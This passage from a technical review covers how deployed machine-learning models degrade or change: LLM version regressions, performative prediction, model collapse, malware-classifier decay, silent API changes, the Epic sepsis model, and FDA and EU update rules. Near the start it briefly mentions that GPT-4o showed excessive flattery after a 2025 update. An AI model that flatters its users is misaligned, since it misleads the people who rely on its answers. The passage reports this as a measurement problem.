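Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which both versions are wrong but give different answers, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. A summary has no single right answer, so they measure how closely each version's summary matches a reference and count how often the new version scores lower. Both measures could miss a change in manner, such as the excessive flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o showed after an update in 2025.

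Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in five updates to small open models. They report flips as a share of the cases the old model got right, so their percentages are higher than they would be under Yan and colleagues' definition. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new model failed on 29.3% of the questions the old one had answered correctly, or 12% of all the questions. On school mathematics problems, it failed on only 2.6% of those the old model had solved.

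Part of the difference is probably due to guessing. The old model answered more than 90% of the school problems correctly, but only about 42% of the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers had both models answer without working through the problem. Some of the old model's correct multiple-choice answers were therefore lucky, and a new model can't be expected to repeat them.

Since an operator can keep the old model available, Sheng and Lu tried to predict which questions would flip and send them back to it. On the multiple-choice questions, low confidence in the new model predicted flips well, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, it was only slightly better than chance. They then tested the idea on three combinations of update and task, sending 10% of the questions to the old model. Signals that compared the two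 versions identified 27% to 31% of the negative flips. However, the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one case, didn't change in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The third test had only 17 negative flips, and the researchers had chosen the signal after seeing the results.

The choice of prompt also affects how often an update causes regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the regression rate was 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. But the second prompt usually caused more regressions when the update was minor, so an operator can't simply use it for every update. Rolling back to an older model can also cause regressions.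 Going from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements with the first prompt, while going back lost 21.8% of the new model's.

### Predictions that change the outcomes

Some predictions, unlike those discussed so far, change the outcomes they are about. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called this performative prediction in a 2020 paper of the same name.

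Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true risk. The bank begins by predicting 5%, and 7.5% default. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, and then 8.75% default. The predictions approach 10%, where they match the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call the model that predicts 10% performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

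A drift detector would register the default rate doubling and then levelling off. The final, stable model would look perfectly calibrated, although half of the defaults are due to the bank's own predictions. If the bank always predicted 0%, fewer people would default and the squared error would be 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the stable model.

In this example, retraining settles down because each extra point of predicted risk adds less than one point of true risk. If it added more than one, every retraining would raise the predicted risk further until nearly everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In their simulation of loan applicants who altered their data to get better scores, retraining converged only when the applicants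 responded weakly.

More frequent retraining doesn't solve this problem. The bank needs to know what would have happened with a different prediction. It could find out by, for example, offering the lowest rate to a small random group of borrowers. The 1% of mail that Zinkevich advises leaving unfiltered serves a similar purpose.

### Training on a model's own output

The feedback loop is more direct when a model's output becomes training data, as when a language model is trained on web pages that earlier models generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more and more text to which the original model would have assigned a very low probability. By the ninth generation, a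 prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. The model deteriorated much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation.

Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose one message in 1,000 is of a certain kind, and a model generates 1,000 messages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them is of that kind, in which case the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on. Errors in common cases also accumulate, because each generation adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherited.

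Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They analysed linear regression in which each model produces the labels for the next batch of data. If every batch replaces the one before, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times as large as after one. If the developers keep all the batches, the newest one makes up only 1/n of the data in generation n. Its noise moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total after ten generations is

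1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times the error after one generation. However many generations follow, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Experiments with small language models, and with models that generate images and molecules, showed the same pattern. Performance deteriorated when new data replaced the old and stayed roughly stable or improved when the data accumulated.

Keeping the original data therefore prevents the error from growing without limit, at least in these settings, but the training set grows with every generation. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves, also for regression, that if even a small fixed share of the data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. The results are compatible, since an error can stay below a limit without falling to zero. A developer who wants each generation to be better than the last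 still needs new data from outside the loop.

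## Tests of models on later data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what changed and when. With dated records, they can study changes that happened on their own. They train a model on data up to a certain date, freeze it, and measure its errors in each later period. They also need to compare the frozen model with one trained on newer data to tell whether the model is outdated or the task has become harder.

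Suppose a spam filter trained on mail from 2024 correctly classifies 95% of the 2024 mail it wasn't trained on, but 88% of the mail from December 2025. If a filter trained on mail up to November 2025 correctly classifies 93% of the December mail, the old filter's age accounts for five of the seven percentage points lost, and retraining would not have recovered the other two.

### Why random splits flatter a model

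Random splits divide spam campaigns and families of closely related malicious apps between the training and test data. A deployed classifier also has to classify apps from families that didn't exist during its training.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters for two well-known malware classifiers, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN classifies apps by features such as the permissions they request, and MaMaDroid by which functions call which others. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the share of malicious apps that are flagged.

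| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. When benign and malicious apps come from different periods, a classifier can score well by recognising an app's age, for example from its use of newer Android functions.

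The share of malware in the test data also affects the score. Pendlebury and colleagues put the real share on Android at about 10%, but MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from data with 86% malware. When they raised the share to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the apps in chronological order. A rule that calls every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test, but only 0.18 on a test with 10% malware.

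### Malware classifiers with few new labels

To compare classifiers over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT. For scores f₁ to f_N in N successive months, it is

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. This is close to the average monthly score, so it says little about the trend. A classifier that stays at 0.6 gets the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3.

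AUT also depends on where the researchers split the data, an effect that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "Temporal Luck". Over several splits of one dataset, DREBIN had an average AUT of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The gap between the averages is smaller than either standard deviation, so either model could easily score higher on a single split.

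Pendlebury and colleagues also retrained the classifiers every month, using labels either for all the new apps or only for those the classifier was least certain about. DREBIN's AUT was 0.58 without retraining, 0.71 with 709 new labels over the two years, 0.78 with 3,589, and 0.82 with all 71,988. The 709 labels thus closed more than half of the gap between no retraining and full retraining. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 709 labels would take about nine days of work and all 71,988 would take about 900.

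Newer apps have been harder to classify. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, trained ten classifiers on about 68,000 apps from 2021 and retrained them every month. In the main experiment, between 1,700 and 5,600 apps arrived each month, and each classifier received 400 new labels, mostly for the apps it was least certain about. From July 2022 to December 2024, every classifier's F1 score fell, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month (the median slope between all pairs of months). The best classifier's F1 score averaged only 43.5%.

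One likely reason is that the classifiers' uncertainty did not predict their errors well. The 400 least certain apps accounted for at most 31% of a month's errors, compared with about 12% for a random choice, so analysts never saw most of the errors. However, the main experiment has no classifier retrained on all the labels, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the shortage of labels and how much from apps that were harder to classify.

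Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older datasets, where F1 fell only slightly, stayed flat or rose. In one of these runs, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, but the probability that it was less confident about a wrong answer than about a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. An operator monitoring the model's confidence would have had no useful warning of its mistakes.

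Some methods reduce the need for labels by training a model on its own confident predictions. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that this can delay the decline in performance, but that real labels may eventually be needed. The danger is that the model may train on confident mistakes. In Herzog and colleagues' main experiment, the classifier with the best F1 was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of predictions, which was higher than its overall error rate.

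*LAMDA* (2025) makes longer tests possible. It contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. About 37% of the apps are malicious, so a realistic test would have to leave out many of those.

### The 91% figure

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for decay in other fields. They used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, four on patients' waiting times and two on the weather in Basel. On each dataset they tested ridge regression (a form of linear regression), two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. They chose data without abrupt changes, and models that explained 70% to 90% of the variance at the time of training.

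They simulated thousands of deployments, each with a model trained on one year of data up to a random date and tested after a random delay. For each one, they calculated

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training time

A relative error of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues report "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

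The 91% figure depends mostly on two kinds of task, because airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets. People often quote it, too broadly, as the share of machine-learning models that get worse with age. Vela and colleagues also give no cutoff for degradation, so the 91% could include small increases in error as well as disastrous ones. In a separate analysis they call a model accurate as long as its relative error stays below 2, but they don't connect this limit to the 91%.

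The relative error also doesn't compare the old model with a newly trained one. Suppose a share price rises from 100 to 200 dollars and a model's predictions are always off by 1%. Its squared error rises from 1 to 4, giving a relative error of 4, even though its percentage error hasn't changed. A new model might do no better. Vela and colleagues chose the training dates at random to reduce the influence of long-term trends, but the problem remains because the test still comes after the training.

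Vela and colleagues' more useful result is that models can age differently on the same data. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while ridge regression remained accurate. Their conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift seems too strong, because a frozen model computes the same function every day, so its expected error can change only if the inputs or the right answers change. The experiment does show that a change too gradual to look alarming can make one model inaccurate and barely affect another.

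Some errors also followed a yearly cycle, even for waiting times and flight delays that showed no obvious seasonal pattern. Testing a model only once, six months after training, could therefore make a seasonal effect look like permanent decay.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An online language model may change while its users' questions stay the same, so researchers ask different versions the same questions and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* for the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT.

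One task was to decide whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that in the first version of the study, GPT-4 was right on 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and also tested 500 composite numbers that had no factors below 30. They found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, neither version was really checking for factors.

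Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. However, the composites were a random sample from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites. It could have done nearly as well by answering "composite" for numbers with those endings and "prime" for all others.

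The June version had also stopped following an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. In March, that instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, even though the reasoning was often only a partial check.

The other disputed task was to write programs for 50 easy problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which made them invalid as code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed this extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. With only 50 problems, this improvement could be due to chance.

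Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires most of its capabilities in expensive initial training that developers don't repeat. Cheaper fine-tuning afterwards changes how it responds to a given prompt. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities but acknowledged that a change in behaviour can be just as bad for users. A company that ran GPT-4's programs without cleaning them up would have seen the fall from 52% to 10%.

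Formatting could also make a newer version look better. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an agent, a program that used the model to search Wikipedia and answer questions. The agent's score rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the newer one, partly because the agent could not read the format of the March version's answers.

### Detecting changes behind an API

Developers usually reach a language model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests. A developer who suspects an unannounced change doesn't know which version is answering, and different answers alone don't prove that the model changed, because its answers vary anyway. Chen and colleagues, who knew which version they were querying, gave the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, and 3% to 7% of its answers changed. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, far more than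 chance variation would explain.

The simplest way to monitor a model is to ask it the same questions repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) did this every month and every day with questions from 21 benchmarks. Collecting long answers to many questions is expensive, so later methods are designed to get more information from each request.

The method from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of up to 20 possible tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the service processes each request together with other users' requests. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over ten requests and compares the averages with those from an earlier date. It then shuffles the old and new results, as in an MMD test, to check whether chance could explain the difference.

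The researchers tested this method on their benchmark TinyChange, which contains 290 modified versions of five small open models. They compared the method with *Model Equality Testing*, which uses longer answers to 25 prompts, and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions. AUC (also called AUROC) here measures how well a method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

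| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| *Model Equality Testing* | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The first and last rows differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, where their confidence intervals overlap. For some changes, though, tracking log probabilities was far more sensitive. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were deleted, and *Model Equality Testing* only when half were.

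Hourly tests of an unchanged service at the 1% significance level would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Even a real change may be harmless, since the method detects new hardware as well as a new model.

The researchers checked 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The rate of likely changes varied a lot between providers. They found nine at Fireworks in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, or about two per service per year, and 11 at Chutes in a combined 13 years, or fewer than one per service per year.

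Most services can't be monitored this way, because only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which the two most probable reply tokens are almost equally likely.

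The method also uses a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable token more strongly. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the model chooses the higher one with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

When two possible outputs have tied scores, the model picks each with a probability of 50%. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that output rises only to 50.5%, a change that would take tens of thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%, which a few dozen requests would usually reveal. If the scores had been far apart, the update would not have changed the model's answer.

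Chauvin and colleagues send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. They then sample the answers to these prompts repeatedly and check later whether the mix has changed. On the same set of modified models, the method performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only text. They also found suitable prompts for most of the 131 live services they tried, which came from 34 providers.

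Faults that affect only some requests are harder to detect. In 2025, errors at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model at their peak. If such errors occur at random, a test of ten requests has a 17% chance of encountering none. Otherwise, usually only one or two of the ten answers would be affected.

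## Medical models followed in live use, and the rules for updating them

Medicine has some of the best evidence on models in live use, because hospitals record what happens to each patient and regulators collect reports of faulty devices. This evidence is harder to interpret than a test on stored records, because doctors and nurses act on a live model's predictions and can change the outcome it predicted.

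### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so many US hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient again every 15 minutes.

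*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The study excluded stays in which staff could have received live alerts, because their reactions would have biased the results.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

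Part of this gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment and which give little information about when sepsis began. Wong, Otles and colleagues used clinical criteria that give each case a time of onset, and they counted only predictions made before onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition, but that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

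Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals, in which the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis. This resembles the spam filter that learns from the junk folder, except that the live model does receive the doctor's order, but too late for it to be useful.

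Epic had also built the model on older data, from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The validation can't show how much the data's age mattered. It also isn't evidence of drift, since the model may have been just as inaccurate on its first day in Michigan.

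According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model was meant to identify hard-to-recognise patients who might otherwise be missed. That is a reasonable standard, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little. By this standard, the model found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether 183 earlier warnings would justify the other alerts depends on how quickly staff can dismiss false alerts and whether they start to ignore all alerts.

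Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

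### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Its training labels come from Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version kept running silently in the background, so they could compare both versions on the same patients. The new one had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. For each site, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

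| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied its threshold from another could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few. The last column covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from that period as unreliable. If we count these patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. But some of them may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have made no difference.

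The scoring method also favours the model. If a patient stays for two weeks, a single alert on the first day counts as a success even if sepsis begins on the tenth. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore also checked whether sepsis followed each high score within 12 hours. On this measure, there were 21 to 35 alerts for every correct one. Suppressing repeated alerts for eight hours reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

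The new version kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. This is much better evidence of usefulness than there was for the original model, but the study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

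### An alert switched off during COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the problem to COVID-19. They say the change in patients altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts.

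Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in two separate weeks, one three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and one three weeks after. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. This was partly because the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 as hospitals cancelled planned operations. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, that fall would have raised the share to 14%, but alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day.

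The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model had become worse at detecting sepsis. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and the alerts may have identified some of them correctly. But an alert that prompts staff to follow the routine for bacterial sepsis may be the wrong response to a viral disease. As with the chest X-ray detector that raised alarms while accuracy stayed stable, the alert counts show a large change but not whether it was harmful. The burden on nurses, however, was already clear, and it was reason enough to pause the alerts before anyone had collected labels.

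Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals give staff an easy way to report such problems, and that a committee track changes in equipment, patients and clinical practice. A new coding system for diagnoses, for example, can change a model's inputs even if the patients are the same.

### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 200, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and 40% of its alerts are correct.

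Now doctors treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations expected among those patients. Only 40 flagged patients deteriorate, along with the 20 whom the model missed. In the hospital's records, the model's sensitivity is now 40 out of 60, or 67%, and only 20% of its alerts look correct. Both figures would have been zero if the treatment had worked every time, even though the model's predictions are the same in all these cases.

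If a hospital retrained on these records, the new model would learn that patients like those flagged have a 20% risk instead of 40%. With an alert threshold of 30%, it would stop flagging them, doctors would stop giving them the extra treatment, and more of them would deteriorate. This is another case of performative prediction, but here the prediction helps prevent the outcome instead of causing it.

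Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the share of its alerts that looked correct was about 65% too low. They also derived a correction. For the share of correct alerts, it is

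true share = observed share + (share of all patients in whom alerts prevented the outcome) / (share of all patients flagged)

In the example, alerts prevented the outcome in 40 of 1,000 patients (4%), and the model flagged 20%. The true share is therefore 20% + 4%/20% = 40%, as it should be. The accuracy of the "no alert" answers needs no correction if the model affects treatment only through its alerts.

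Nobody can observe the 4% directly. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many more patients receive the treatment once the model is introduced and how much the treatment lowers their risk. If an additional 20% of patients get a treatment that lowers their risk by 20 points on average, the result is 4%. The calculation needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, but doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could make a good treatment look harmful. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, which rules out a model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

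Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a direct answer, much like the 1% of mail that Zinkevich leaves unfiltered. But once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them may put patients at risk. Adding treatment to the model's inputs may make its predictions even less accurate. Treated patients are usually sicker, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk, even though treatment has improved their outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes models that instead estimate what would happen under a specified treatment, preferably using data from randomised trials.

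For sepsis, the bias can also go the other way. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if doctors have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts both may turn a doubtful case into a recorded one, making the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The bias could also have favoured the new version over the old one, since only the new version's alerts reached staff. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

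Models are also harder to monitor when outcomes arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as survival after 5 days for a model that predicts survival after 30 days. This shortens the wait for labels, but treatment can change the earlier outcome as well as the later one.

### Detecting and correcting shift at seven hospitals

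Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested shift detection and retraining on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its deployment on data from 2019 and 2020. They applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to the model's outputs to detect shifts without labels.

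Some results were hard to anticipate. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, as a typical cause of shift, but Subasri and colleagues detected no shift after two of the Toronto hospitals introduced such a test. At another hospital, changes in the number of two other blood tests did produce detectable shifts, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round.

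The detector found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole. When the researchers tested 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. An operator who tests several months of data at once could miss a short but serious change.

Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or keeping the original model. The best version tested 1,000 encounters at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. Subasri and colleagues report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the original model would have had to fall to 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, but it scored 0.75 to 0.87 on the diagnosis groups for which they give results. Retraining plausibly helped, but the size of the gain needs checking.

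They also found that retraining could do harm. Training for too long on recent patients made the model lose older patterns, and adding more data from community hospitals steadily reduced its accuracy at academic ones. They compared many settings before reporting the best, so a hospital that had to choose in advance would probably gain less. Because the deployment was simulated, no doctor acted on the predictions, so treatment could not distort the labels as it would in live use.

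### Recalls and adverse-event reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps records of medical device recalls and of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects or withdraws the device, and the correction may be only a software update.

Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 events, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many of the faults were present from the start, but the figure is partly an effect of timing, because many of the devices hadn't been on sale long enough to have later recalls.

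Drift is unlikely to show up in such records. Suppose a device that detects fractures used to miss 5% of them and now misses 8%. Across hospitals that together see 1,000 fractures a month, missed fractures would rise from 50 to 80. But a hospital with 20 fractures a month would average 1.6 misses instead of 1, and each would look like an ordinary mistake. Even if every hospital reported every miss, the FDA would also need to know how many patients the device had examined. A hospital can also pause an alert after complaints, as Michigan did, without creating a recall.

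Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the FDA's adverse-event reports and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Systematic monitoring by manufacturers would partly make up for this, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for it. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to do this monitoring.

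### Planned updates under FDA rules

A manufacturer that finds drift may want to retrain its model, but a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

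Suppose a company sells a sepsis alert and wants to retrain it every year to reduce false alerts. It would proceed as follows:

1. **Describe the change.** The company states that it will refit the model on newer patients, with the same inputs and for the same purpose.
2. **Set out the method.** It specifies how it will collect and label the data, how it will retrain, which tests the new model must pass and how it will release the update. For example, the new model must catch at least 80% of sepsis cases, both overall and among patients over 65, and raise fewer false alerts than the old one.
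3. **Assess the effects.** It explains the benefits and risks of the change, and how the tests limit the risks.
4. **Get the plan authorised.** The FDA reviews it together with the application for the device.
5. **Retrain and test.** If the new model catches 82% of cases overall and 81% among older patients, with fewer false alerts, the company can release it and must document the update.

If the new model catches 84% of cases overall but only 74% among older patients, the company can't release it under the plan, despite the better average. It also can't use the plan to add a new input or extend the alert to children. Those changes would need a separate review.

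The tests need enough data to be meaningful. With 400 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The labels matter just as much, because treatment prompted by the old model's alerts may have prevented some of the predicted cases. The company could then reject a good update or approve one that had learned not to flag treatable patients. In its plan for this kind of alert, the company should therefore explain how it will account for treatment.

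### Monitoring duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Hospitals that use the system must monitor it too and inform the provider of risks.

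Article 15 deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. Such a loop can form when an alert leads to patients being treated and they then appear to have been at low risk. The article clearly covers a model that updates itself every day, but it is less clear whether it covers one that its provider retrains once a year.

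Like the FDA, the EU allows for planned changes. A system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for a change if its provider described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

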